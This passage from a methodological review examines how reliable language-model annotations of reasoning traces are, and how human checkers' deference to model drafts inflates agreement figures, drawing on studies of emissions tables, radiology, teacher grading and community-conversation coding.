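According to the paper, these figures measure agreement between automatic and human labels, not between reviewers. The 0.58 could therefore mean that the pipeline often mislabels how a response combines its conditions, or that two people would often disagree about it too.

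The pipeline also labels too many justifications as incomplete. When it labelled one complete, the reviewers agreed 92.7 per cent of the time, but it labelled only 78.5 per cent of the justifications they considered complete as such. This affects the paper's main finding, that 40.2 per cent of correct answers come with an incomplete justification. If the same error rates held for those answers, the share with a complete justification would rise from 59.8 per cent to 59.8 × 0.927 / 0.785, or about 71 per cent, and the incomplete share would fall by over a quarter, to about 29 per cent. This correction is rough, because the reviewed sample wasn't limited to correct answers.

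### What a step does

The mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld built a theory of problem solving from recordings of students thinking aloud, dividing their work into episodes such as reading, planning and verifying. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this scheme to 38 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes long reasoning traces. Two of the researchers tested a draft guidebook on five solutions and revised it, and three trained annotators labelled the rest. They gave each of 915 paragraphs one of three labels and each of 3,087 sentences one of seven.

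The team then gave GPT-4.1 the same task with different amounts of guidance. The table shows how often its labels matched the human ones.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Paragraphs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 44.4% | 59.5% |
| Labelled examples as well | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| The guidebook as well | 74.0% | 67.6% |
| Both | 75.7% | 68.1% |

The guidebook helped most with paragraphs, although there were only three labels to choose from. One of them, "General", means that the paragraph works directly on solving the problem, which the name doesn't make clear. Paragraphs that plan how to verify a result are also hard to label. Annotators label them by their main purpose and label the planning at the sentence level. Much of the model's apparent error under basic instructions probably arose because those instructions left out these conventions, and a person without the guidebook might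 have done little better.

Li, Zhang and colleagues report higher agreement for GPT-4.1 with both aids on a test set of 30 per cent of the data, at 80.5 per cent with a kappa of 0.76. The same setup matched the human labels on only 68.1 per cent of all the sentences. A random sample of about 900 sentences would almost never differ from the whole by 12 points, so the kappa of 0.76 may be too high.

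In the test, GPT-4.1's most common mistake was to label analysis as verification, and it often mislabelled calculation as verification too. Adding up the published table of errors shows that it labelled 28 per cent of sentences "Verify", while people gave that label to 20 per cent. A study that used GPT-4.1's labels to measure how much DeepSeek-R1 checks its work would overstate the amount of checking by about 40 per cent.

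BERT, a much smaller and older language model that the team trained on the human labels, matched the human label on fewer sentences (73.2 per cent), but its share of "Verify" labels was closer to the human share, at 19 per cent against 18 per cent. This was because it wrongly applied the label about as often as it missed it. A labeller with a higher kappa is therefore not always better for estimating how common a category is.

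A second study by some of the same researchers, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025), applied the scheme on a much larger scale, to 410,991 sentences from 15 models working on 100 problems. The researchers added an eighth category for stating the final answer. To choose an automatic annotator, they labelled 7,067 sentences by hand and compared four models' labels with their own. GPT-5's labels matched best, with a kappa of 0.83, so they used it to label the full collection. They call the hand-labelled sentences "human-verified" but describe annotating them manually, which suggests that people chose the labels themselves.

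GPT-4.1 also reached 0.83 in this study, about 0.001 behind GPT-5. It had scored 0.76 in the first study, so a better model can't explain the rise. The problems were different, the team had refined the scheme, and the category for final answers is probably easy to recognise. The new prompt also included the model's earlier labels and required a reason for each new one. Kappa depends on the scheme, prompt and texts as well as the model.

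The sample is also effectively smaller than its 7,067 sentences suggest, because they all come from solutions to nine problems, and sentences about the same problem tend to resemble one another. Solutions to the other 91 problems may contain kinds of reasoning that do not appear in the sample.

Zhou and colleagues had three annotators sort 60 passages from agents' traces into six functions, such as planning, reasoning and verification, without seeing the model's labels. Pairs of annotators agreed on 63.2 per cent of passages on average (kappa 0.47). GPT-5.6-sol agreed with individual annotators on 76.0 per cent on average (kappa 0.64).

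When Zhou and colleagues compared the same model labels with the majority vote of the annotators instead, agreement rose to 90.9 per cent and kappa to 0.87. A majority vote removes slips that only one person makes. It also removed five passages on which the annotators had no majority, which were probably among the hardest. Both kappas are legitimate estimates, 0.64 of how well the model matches one annotator and 0.87 of how well it matches a group on passages where the group has a majority.

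### The effect of the matching rule

When a step can have more than one label, researchers must also decide what counts as agreement. In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked two doctoral students to label 775 steps from traces that answer factual questions. The students gave each step one or two of 15 labels for reasoning strategies, such as retrieval, framing and self-verification. When only identical sets of labels counted as agreement, the students reached 51.3 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.51. When it was enough for one student's labels to include all of the other's, agreement rose to 83.4 per cent and kappa to 0.83.

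Suppose one student labels a step "retrieval" and the other labels it "retrieval" and "evaluation". The looser rule counts this as agreement, which is fair if a study needs only the main strategy of each step, and one of the students did tend to give a single dominant label. But if a study counts how often models evaluate their own ideas, the looser rule would hide the students' disagreement about whether this step includes an evaluation.

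The looser rule should also increase chance agreement, because a single label matches any pair that contains it. Yet the reported kappas imply chance agreement of only about 1 per cent under both rules. "Retrieval" alone makes up a quarter of the labels in the training data. If two people each gave one label per step at random, at the frequencies in that data, they would agree about 13 per cent of the time. Using that figure for chance agreement would lower the looser kappa only from 0.83 to about 0.81, so most of the rise from 0.51 comes from the rule.

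Wang and colleagues produced their training labels with a pipeline in which DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o each propose labels, and if the two proposals can't be combined, GPT-5 decides. The next table compares this pipeline with the students, and includes the two comparisons by Zhou and colleagues that also measured agreement between people.

| Target and rule | Model–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
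|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 17 error types | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Zhou and colleagues, six step functions | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Wang and colleagues, 15 strategies, strict rule | 0.45 and 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Wang and colleagues, 15 strategies, looser rule | 0.89 and 0.78 | 0.83 |

In all four rows, the model agrees with people about as much as they agree with each other. That agreement ranges from moderate to high, and the highest figures come from the looser rule. The main text of *MR-ALIGN* gives another figure, 0.7855, but it compares the pipeline with DeepSeek-chat, one of the two models that supply the pipeline's labels, rather than with people.

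Wang and colleagues argue that disagreement over single steps matters little for their purpose, because they use the labels only to estimate how often one strategy follows another. They estimated these probabilities from three sets of automatic labels and found average differences between sets of 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. These differences are not negligible, because with 15 strategies the average probability is only about 6.7 per cent. Added up over the 15 possible next strategies, they mean that switching from one set of labels to another changes where about 8 to 10 per cent of transitions lead. The comparison also involves only automatic labels, so it can't reveal an error that all three sets share.

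### Tuning a prompt to expert labels

If a guidebook improves a model's labels, researchers can also try to improve the guidebook automatically. Chen and colleagues did this for their seventeen categories of reasoning step. Their method, CAPO (Constrained Automatic Prompt Optimisation), leaves the labelling model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, unchanged and searches for better instructions. It starts with a prompt that describes the categories and repeats three operations:

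1. **Mutation:** a language model studies a trace on which the labels differ from the experts' labels, and adds advice to the prompt.
2. **Reproduction:** a language model merges two successful prompts into one.
3. **Elimination:** the method scores all the prompts against expert labels and drops the worst.

The output format never changes, and the category descriptions can change only within limits. Advice goes into a separate, open part of the prompt. These limits are meant to keep the search from adapting to quirks of the few expert-labelled traces. The team had 30 of these traces and used half for the search and half for testing. After one round, the new prompts did better than a rival method that showed the model a similar trace with expert labels.

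The kappas, also quoted in the first section, were 0.81 over all labels and 0.59 with every category weighted equally. The rare categories with low agreement include counterfactual thinking (asking what would have happened otherwise) and causal attribution. This matters because the paper concludes that reasoning models seldom reflect in these deeper ways. If the labelling model missed half of the causal attributions, they would look half as common as they are.

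The finding that the models' final checks are mostly superficial would stand even if the rare labels were poor, because some of the evidence for it doesn't depend on the labels. Chen and colleagues also compared the models' answers before and after these checks. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections concerned formatting. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

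Other findings, such as the claim that successful traces contain more steps that organise information, depend entirely on the labels. To test whether these findings hold when model labels replace human ones, the team calculated how much more often each category appears in correct traces than in incorrect ones. They then checked whether the estimate from model labels fell within the interval from human labels.

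| Category | Interval from human labels | Estimate from model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Organising information | −0.067 to +0.094 | +0.011 |
| Generating hypotheses | −0.048 to +0.018 | −0.041 |
| Recalling analogies | −0.061 to +0.008 | −0.030 |
| Checking one's own reasoning | −0.073 to +0.092 | −0.018 |

All four estimates pass, but the test is weak. The human labels cover only 15 correct and 15 incorrect traces, and every interval includes zero, so these labels alone don't show that any of the four differences exists. An estimate of −0.05 for organising information would also have passed, though it would contradict the paper's claim. The paper reports a difference of more than 0.04 for this behaviour in its main analysis. Distinguishing an effect of that size from zero would require an interval about half as wide, and so roughly four times as many hand-labelled traces.

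The human labels behind the 0.81 may not all have been blind, meaning made without seeing a draft. Chen and colleagues took them from the human annotations that, as noted earlier, annotators made by correcting CAPO's drafts. This suggests that some of the test labels started as CAPO's output. But CAPO learns from expert labels, so either people labelled some traces before it could make drafts, or the first drafts came from its starting prompt. The paper doesn't identify which labels began as drafts, so readers can't tell whether the 0.81 measures agreement with blind labels, reviewed labels or a mixture. It also doesn't report agreement between the human annotators.

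### How shared drafts inflate agreement

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the share of items on which the model and a person would agree if the person worked blind, and *h* the share on which two people working blind would agree. Suppose that a checker adopts the draft without judging it on a share *r* of items, the deference rate, and judges the others exactly as if there were no draft. The checker then agrees with the model on all items in the first group and on a share *a* of the others:

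agreement with the model = *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*

For two checkers who see the same drafts, the three cases from the earlier *MedPRMBench* calculation (both defer, one defers, neither defers) add up to:

agreement between checkers = *r*² + 2*r*(1 − *r*)*a* + (1 − *r*)²*h*

Now suppose that *a* and *h* are both 0.6:

| Deference rate | Agreement with the model | Agreement between checkers |
|---|---|---|
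| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

At a deference rate of 0.5, agreement with the model rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and agreement between checkers rises to 0.70. The model then appears to match people better than they match each other, although it didn't when they worked blind. When *a* and *h* are equal, this false advantage is *r*(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*), which is largest when checkers defer on half of the items. Papers often compare these two figures to argue that a model can replace an annotator, but reviewed labels bias the comparison towards the model.

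Kappa doesn't remove the problem. If chance agreement stays the same, both formulas also hold with kappas in place of *a* and *h*. With four equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.25, so a blind agreement of 0.60 gives a kappa of 0.47. At a deference rate of 0.5, kappa rises to 0.73 with the model and 0.60 between checkers. If all of Chen and colleagues' test labels had begun as the drafts under test, the blind kappa would be 0.73 instead of 0.81 at a deference rate of 0.3, and 0.62 at a rate of 0.5. Nobody has measured the rate in that study, so these figures show only how sensitive the result is to deference.

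The formulas assume that deference is independent of the item and of what the other checker does. Tired checkers may defer on the hardest items, where they would have disagreed most, which would make the inflation larger. The inflation would be smaller if they defer mainly on easy items, where they would have agreed anyway. Two checkers may also defer on the same items. If they always did, their agreement in the example would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 instead of 0.70. The formulas also leave out anchoring, which can influence checkers even when they judge an item themselves.

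Zhou and colleagues provide a small test of these predictions. Their three annotators labelled 60 passages with the model's labels hidden and 60 others with its suggestions visible. Based on the hidden-label results, we would expect a deference rate of 0.5 to produce 88 per cent agreement with the model and 79 per cent between people. The observed figures were 67.2 and 67.7 per cent. Compared with the hidden-label passages, agreement between people was slightly higher, but agreement with the model was nine points lower.

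With only 60 passages in each group, a fall of that size could be due to chance. The two groups also contained different passages, and the second group may have been harder. Unless it was much harder, the result still counts against heavy deference in this case. Separating deference from difficulty would require labels for the same passages with and without suggestions, and the experiment on community conversations discussed later comes closer to providing them.

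## How often do checkers catch a wrong label?

Deferring to a draft label does harm only when the label is wrong. To measure how often people accept wrong labels, researchers usually plant the errors themselves. Beck and colleagues did this in an experiment with 2,784 people.

### Errors planted in emissions tables

The participants were US residents who did paid tasks on the platform Prolific. Each of them saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with one value "according to the AI", such as a company's emissions from purchased electricity in 2020, and the participant marked it as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually prepared the values by hand, basing the errors on ones that language models had made on similar tables. Everybody saw the same three tables first. The results come from the other seven, where four values were wrong and three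 were right.

The team varied three things at random. Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a draft, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three drafts were either all correct or all incorrect. Half of the participants were told before they started that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation.

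The participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt values, such as those with a wrong digit, and about 77 per cent of values taken from the wrong cell, which belonged to another year or another category of emissions. But they caught only 31 per cent of values that broke one of the task's definition rules, such as the rules that a value must cover the whole company and must be an absolute amount, not a percentage. The tutorial explained these rules, and they appeared at the bottom of every screen.

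This last kind of error is the most like an error in reasoning. A checker can find a misspelt or misplaced value by comparing the draft with the table, but a value that breaks a rule can look correct until the checker applies the rule. Step 3 of the shop price example is similar, because both changes are 25 per cent and the mistake is in the conclusion drawn from them.

The analogy is limited, though, because the task was data extraction, with one right answer per table and no step-by-step argument to follow. The 31 per cent may also come from a single table, since four of the seven tables had wrong drafts and there were four kinds of error (counting wrong year and wrong category separately). The result shows that detection can fall steeply when a checker has to apply a concept, but it is not an estimate of how many faulty reasoning steps people would miss.

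Participants judged about two thirds of the seven drafts correctly. Accepting every draft would have been right 43 per cent of the time, so the review improved these labels. But no real project would use a model that gets more than half of its labels wrong. If each kind of error occurred once, the published figures imply that participants accepted about a third of the wrong drafts and rejected about a third of the right ones. For a model that is wrong on 10 per cent of items, the formula from the first section then gives 0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.33, or 33 per cent wrong labels after review.

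Most of the correct drafts that participants rejected came from one difficult table about the company BlackBerry. Without that table, they rejected only about 10 per cent of correct drafts, and the same calculation gives about 12 per cent wrong labels, still no better than the drafts. These figures are only an illustration, because people might reject fewer drafts if most drafts were correct.

### Effort

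Rejecting a draft often takes more work than accepting it. In *MedPRMBench*, a physician who rejected an error map had to write a new one. The condition in which participants had to type the correct value tests whether this extra work changes what people accept.

Requiring participants to supply corrections made them reject fewer drafts, both right and wrong, without measurably lowering their accuracy. In the preprint's abstract, Beck and colleagues report that the requirement reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong drafts. The abstract of the journal version, published in April 2026, repeats the finding about wrong drafts and gives no accuracy result for this condition. In the raw comparison, participants who had to supply corrections were slightly more accurate, at 68 per cent against 66 (p = 0.028), because they also rejected fewer right drafts. In a regression that adjusts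 for participants' characteristics and time on the task, they still made fewer corrections and rejected fewer right drafts, but accuracy no longer differed.

*Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral dissertation (Beck, 2025), gives the full regression table for an earlier version of the study, from which the size of these effects can be estimated. Averaged over the other two conditions, the coefficients imply that a participant in the regression's reference group would reject about 7 percentage points fewer right drafts and accept about 5 points more wrong ones. With four wrong drafts and three right ones, the gain and the loss nearly cancel.

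In a project where most drafts are right, the requirement would raise accuracy, because it would protect many right labels and let through only a few more wrong ones. But it would probably replace checkers' scattered mistakes with the model's systematic ones, so a researcher who wants to know where models' reasoning fails could be worse off with the more accurate dataset. The team suggests having one group judge the drafts and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody saves work by accepting a draft.

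The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to either kind of mistake. It may have been too small or too unlikely to motivate most people. The team also suggests that participants were already doing their best, in which case money couldn't help them apply a concept they didn't understand.

In Beck's regression, among otherwise similar people in the reference group, the fastest quarter of participants accepted about 32 per cent of wrong drafts, and each of the three slower quarters accepted about 20 per cent. Participants chose their own pace, so careful people may have been both slower and better at catching errors. Still, the pattern suggests that some errors got through because people rushed, and that more time helped little beyond a certain point.

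### Plausible drafts and trusted sources

Among participants surveyed about their attitudes to AI, the more favourable half accepted about 39 per cent of wrong drafts and the more sceptical half about 32 per cent. These figures are based on the coefficients in the dissertation and are again for the reference group. The sceptics also rejected more right drafts but were more accurate overall. Participants who hadn't taken the survey, more than half of the total, performed much like the favourable group.

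Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. But in the dissertation's version of the regression, which splits attitudes only at the median, time on the task and one comparison between ethnic groups have larger coefficients than attitudes for accepting wrong drafts. At the rates in that regression, sceptics produce better labels only if more than about a quarter of the drafts are wrong. Below that, the extra right drafts they reject outnumber the extra wrong drafts they catch. Hiring people who distrust AI could therefore make the labels worse if the model is good.

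Weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments in which people classified samples with the help of biased AI advice. Participants who accepted more of the bad advice also found the AI more helpful (a correlation of 0.43) and were more willing to trust AI in health care (0.35). These opinions may have affected how much advice they accepted, but may also have resulted from the task. The emissions checkers answered the survey about their attitudes a week before their task, which largely rules out the possibility that the task shaped their answers.

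In the emissions task, starting with three wrong drafts had no measurable effect on how participants treated the next seven. By contrast, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 577 people that those who saw an AI make more errors in diagrams used it less. The two results are compatible because a checker has to judge every draft, while someone who can choose whether to use a tool can stop using it. A checker who misses the early errors also has no reason to become suspicious.

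A draft can also gain credibility from its supposed source. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark one piece of student work each. The work already had a grade of 5 out of 10, randomly labelled as coming from a colleague or an AI. A note beside each of the five answers showed whether it was correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade. This was 8 in one version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the other, where one was.

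When the grade of 5 was too low, teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they believed a colleague had given the 5 and 1.59 points if they believed an AI had. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, the difference was 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22 per cent of the gap under the "colleague" label. When the 5 was too high, the average gap was 1.93 points under the "colleague" label and 1.81 under the "AI" label, a difference that chance could easily explain.

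A teacher who left the 5 in place would have been 3 points off. Most of the remaining gap had nothing to do with the AI label, since it also appeared when the grade came from a colleague. No teachers marked the work without a suggested grade, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the suggestion and how much from ordinary differences in marking.

Goulas and colleagues explain the extra deference to harsh AI grades mainly by teachers' belief in the AI's ability. That explanation is shaky, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, and they gave these ratings after choosing a grade. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. If those differences are real, checkers who are AI researchers, as in *AudioProcessBench*,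 may be especially prone to this deference.

The wording of a reasoning trace also affects how often people catch its errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 crowdworkers each read one trace in which a model judged whether the behaviour in an image and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers planted errors in most of the traces and varied how certain the wording was, then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

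Confident phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds of a participant reporting an error by about 39 per cent compared with neutral wording. That would lower a detection rate of 69 per cent to 58 per cent. Confident wording hardly changed how far people agreed with the model's verdict or trusted it, so a survey of their trust wouldn't have revealed the problem. People who agreed more with the verdict also reported fewer errors (a correlation of −0.29), which suggests that checkers may be less critical of reasoning when they like its conclusion.

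### Expertise

Someone who doesn't understand a subject can't correct a draft about it, however suspicious or hard-working they are. In the BlackBerry table, the draft value was right, but participants had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see that. Only 21 per cent accepted it. Lack of knowledge made participants reject this correct value, and it also made them accept the values that broke a definition rule.

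Because no group in that experiment worked without drafts, it can't separate ignorance from anchoring.

An experiment with radiologists shows how expertise changes the response to wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

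| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. Their difference in skill appeared only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those ratings wrong. A project that judges its checkers by their accuracy on ordinary drafts, most of which are right, could easily conclude that cheap checkers are as good as expensive ones.

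The correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, so the left-hand column doesn't show how well they would have done alone. The drop between the columns therefore combines the loss of a useful suggestion with the effect of a misleading one.

Experts did better in two other studies. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, before seeing an AI's scores and reasons. They then rated how far they agreed with each of the AI's scores. The researchers had changed some of these scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

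The experts' agreement ratings separated the 26 planted errors from sound scores with an AUC of 0.77. If we pick one planted score and one sound score at random, the planted one has the lower agreement rating about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is useful but far from complete detection, even under favourable conditions. The team kept only errors that an expert could verify from the video, and every expert already had a blind score to compare with the AI's, whereas most checkers see the draft before they have formed a view.

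The experts' average distance from the reference scores also fell with the AI's help, from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Some of this improvement may be misleading, because the researcher who set the reference scores had taken the AI's comments into account.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists who worked with a language model identified most of its hallucinations, and that their assessments contained fewer errors overall. The cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of the model's responses. This figure comes from their own reports, so it can't include hallucinations they all missed.

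### Omissions

When a solution omits a step, the checker has no false sentence to find and usually no draft label to reject. Suppose a solution to the shop problem skips from "the raised price is 100" to "the item costs 75". Every sentence is true, and a checker who reviews the labels one at a time can approve them all. To notice the gap, the checker has to work out what a complete solution would contain.

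Park and colleagues measured how much harder this is. They edited sound reasoning traces to omit an important premise or step, introduce a contradiction, or add an invented detail. The table shows how many participants reported an error in each kind of trace.

| Trace | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Step or premise left out | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

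The figure for sound traces matters because some people report an error wherever they look. People reported errors in 15.5 per cent of sound traces. An omission raised that share by only 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for a contradiction. If one trace in ten had an omission and the rest were sound, people would correctly report an error in 3.9 per cent of all traces (0.1 × 0.394) and wrongly report one in 14.0 per cent (0.9 × 0.155), so only about 22 per cent of the reported errors would be real.

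These participants were untrained, read one trace each and judged moral questions, where people can disagree about which premises are necessary. They also had no draft labels, so the experiment measures how well people notice flawed reasoning, but not how a draft would change that. Mathematicians with a clear labelling rule should do better, but they would probably still find missing steps harder to catch than contradictions, because a missing step isn't on the page to be noticed.

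Model drafts may not make up for this weakness. When the researchers gave the same traces to models, the models also caught contradictions and inventions much more reliably than omissions. Omissions were also the most common error in unedited reasoning from six models. A model that drafts step labels is therefore likely to miss many of the same errors as its checkers.

Adding more models helps less with omissions than with other errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. The study didn't count false alarms, so the systems may also have raised many mistaken objections. The missed omissions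 matter more for a pipeline like that of *AudioProcessBench*, where a trace will probably pass without a human check if both models overlook the same missing step.

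## What happens when there is no single right answer?

Researchers can plant errors only where they know the right answer, which rules out subjective labels such as "inspiring". For such labels, they compare the answers of people who see a model's draft with those of people who see only the text. The comparison shows how much the draft changes the labels, but not whether it improves them.

### How a majority vote hides disagreement

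Suppose five readers label each step of a reasoning trace as easy or hard to follow. All five find step 2 easy, but only three find step 6 easy. A majority vote records both steps as "easy", and a model that labels both "easy" gets full marks, although two of the five readers found step 6 hard. If those two are the only readers without university mathematics, and they are outvoted on step after step, the dataset will not show that such readers have trouble.

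Researchers long treated minority votes as noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, describes how that changed. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in the text. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then found that people disagreed even about whether one sentence follows from another, which looks like a question of logic, and that the disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. Barbara Plank called such differences human label variation.

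Some disagreement is still error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if the annotator had no valid reason for it, for example because they were careless or misread the instructions. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between model answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

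*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes which label an annotator believes is right from how reliably the annotator expresses that belief. Asking the same person twice helps to tell the two apart, because people usually repeat a settled view but seldom repeat a slip. In the data that *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines, some annotators habitually use certain labels more readily than others do, so the result of a vote depends partly on who is voting.

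If several labels are reasonable, a checker can accept the model's draft without making a mistake. But if every checker does this, the dataset will show agreement on a question that readers disagree about.

### The community conversations experiment

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strong this effect can be. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Annotators labelled quotes from two series of recorded community conversations, one in New York about COVID-19 and vaccine decisions and one in Boston about life in marginalised communities. Community partners had written a codebook for each series, with 20 themes for New York and 41 for Boston. Annotators could give a quote any number of themes, or none.

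The team drew 200 quotes from each series, and five crowdworkers labelled each quote in every condition. A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels for the New York quotes, each in a different form:

- a line of text headed "Suggested tags"
- the same line headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- the suggested labels already highlighted in the answer form

A fifth New York group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model. For Boston, one group was a control and another saw text suggestions from GPT-4. With seven groups, 200 quotes per group and five annotators per quote, the study needed 7,000 annotations, or 350 people annotating 20 quotes each. Schroeder and colleagues give 350 in the published abstract but 410 in their preprint, perhaps because that figure includes people whose tasks the team reassigned.

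The main measure was the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also gave. The table shows this share for three voting rules. The last two columns give calculated shares, assuming that each annotator automatically adopted 50 or 60 per cent of the suggestions and otherwise voted like the control group.

| Votes needed | Control group | Groups shown GPT-4's labels | Calculated, 50% adopted | Calculated, 60% adopted |
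|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 81% | 89% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 56% | 67% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 24% | 32% |

The calculation assumes that losing labels in the control group received zero, one or two votes equally often. It fits the results well, so a deference rate of a little over half would be enough to explain them, with one exception. All five annotators accepted 38 per cent of suggestions when the form highlighted them, which is higher than either calculated figure.

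Taking a majority vote doesn't protect against this and can make it worse. Suppose that 30 per cent of readers would give a quote a certain label. If five annotators see no suggested label, at least three of them will choose it about 16 per cent of the time. If a model suggests the label and annotators defer half the time, each one chooses it with a probability of 65 per cent, and it wins the vote about 76 per cent of the time. The suggestion therefore raises each annotator's chance of choosing the label by 35 percentage points, but raises the label's chance of entering the dataset by about 60.

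### How reviewed labels inflate a model's score

Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority votes as a gold set and scored GPT-4 against them. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were identical in both calculations, so the entire gain came from the gold set. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The size of the gain varied between themes:

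| Theme | GPT-4's F1, blind labels | GPT-4's F1, reviewed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| The post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The blind labels show a very large difference in how well GPT-4 recognises health education and talk about the future. A researcher with only the reviewed labels would conclude that it recognises both about equally well. The inflation therefore also hides which categories a model and people apply differently, and those categories most need attention.

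Reviewed labels can also change a study's findings. In the control group's labels, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions, with 4 occurrences in 200 quotes. It occurred 19 times in the labels from annotators who saw text suggestions, as often as the wish to get back to normal. Depending on which set it read, a health department would think that data had mattered to hardly any of these residents or to quite a few.

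With suggestions, annotators applied the theme to 19 quotes instead of 4, which was close to GPT-4's own count. The published F1 scores for agreement with GPT-4, 0.36 without suggestions and 0.81 with them, are possible together only if GPT-4 applied the theme to 18 quotes, including all 4 that the control group chose and 15 of the 19 chosen with suggestions. (An appendix table gives GPT-4's count as 12, but then the second score could not exceed 0.77.)

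### Time and confidence

Annotators took longer with suggestions, although the team had expected them to save time. For the New York quotes, they averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's and 91 with Llama's. In Boston the time rose from 72 to 84 seconds. Part of the increase may come from an extra question, because everyone who saw suggestions also had to rate their accuracy and helpfulness for each quote. That question would have to take 12 seconds to explain the whole increase with highlighted labels, and about 24 seconds to explain the increase with GPT-4's text suggestions. The experiment can't rule out a small saving, because no group answered the extra question without seeing suggestions.

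New York annotators who were given suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task and the community better. They did no better on test questions, which people in all conditions failed about 11.6 per cent of the time. The team had chosen quotes for these questions on which nearly everyone agreed in a trial, so the questions tested whether annotators were paying attention, not whether they had adopted the model's reading of a difficult theme. Higher confidence is therefore poor evidence that the labels were better. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them.

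### Are the moved labels worse?

Annotators who saw suggestions labelled the same quotes very differently from those who didn't, with two models and three ways of showing the suggestions. This is strong evidence that suggestions move labels towards the model's, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the moved labels are worse, because it has no independent standard to compare them with. The control group's majority labels are only one reading of the quotes, by crowdworkers whose agreement in a trial was low to medium.

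That majority may be wrong because people overlook things, especially when they have 20 boxes to consider for each quote. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts reveal about their writers, found cases that annotators missed and a model caught. One was the Italian sentence for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the writer is a vegetarian. An expert who reviewed the disagreements between people and the model sided with the model. A model's suggestion improves the data when it reminds an annotator of an obvious label.

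The codebook may have caused some of the disagreement. It defines the theme "reducing barriers" as any mention of an obstacle to a health decision, and its example is a person whose doctor didn't listen, but the name suggests help that removes an obstacle. GPT-4's prompt always included the definitions. The annotators had read them beforehand and could open them again, but the form showed only the names. The control group gave this theme to 6 quotes, and GPT-4 used it far more often. The model may have followed the codebook more closely than the people did on this theme.

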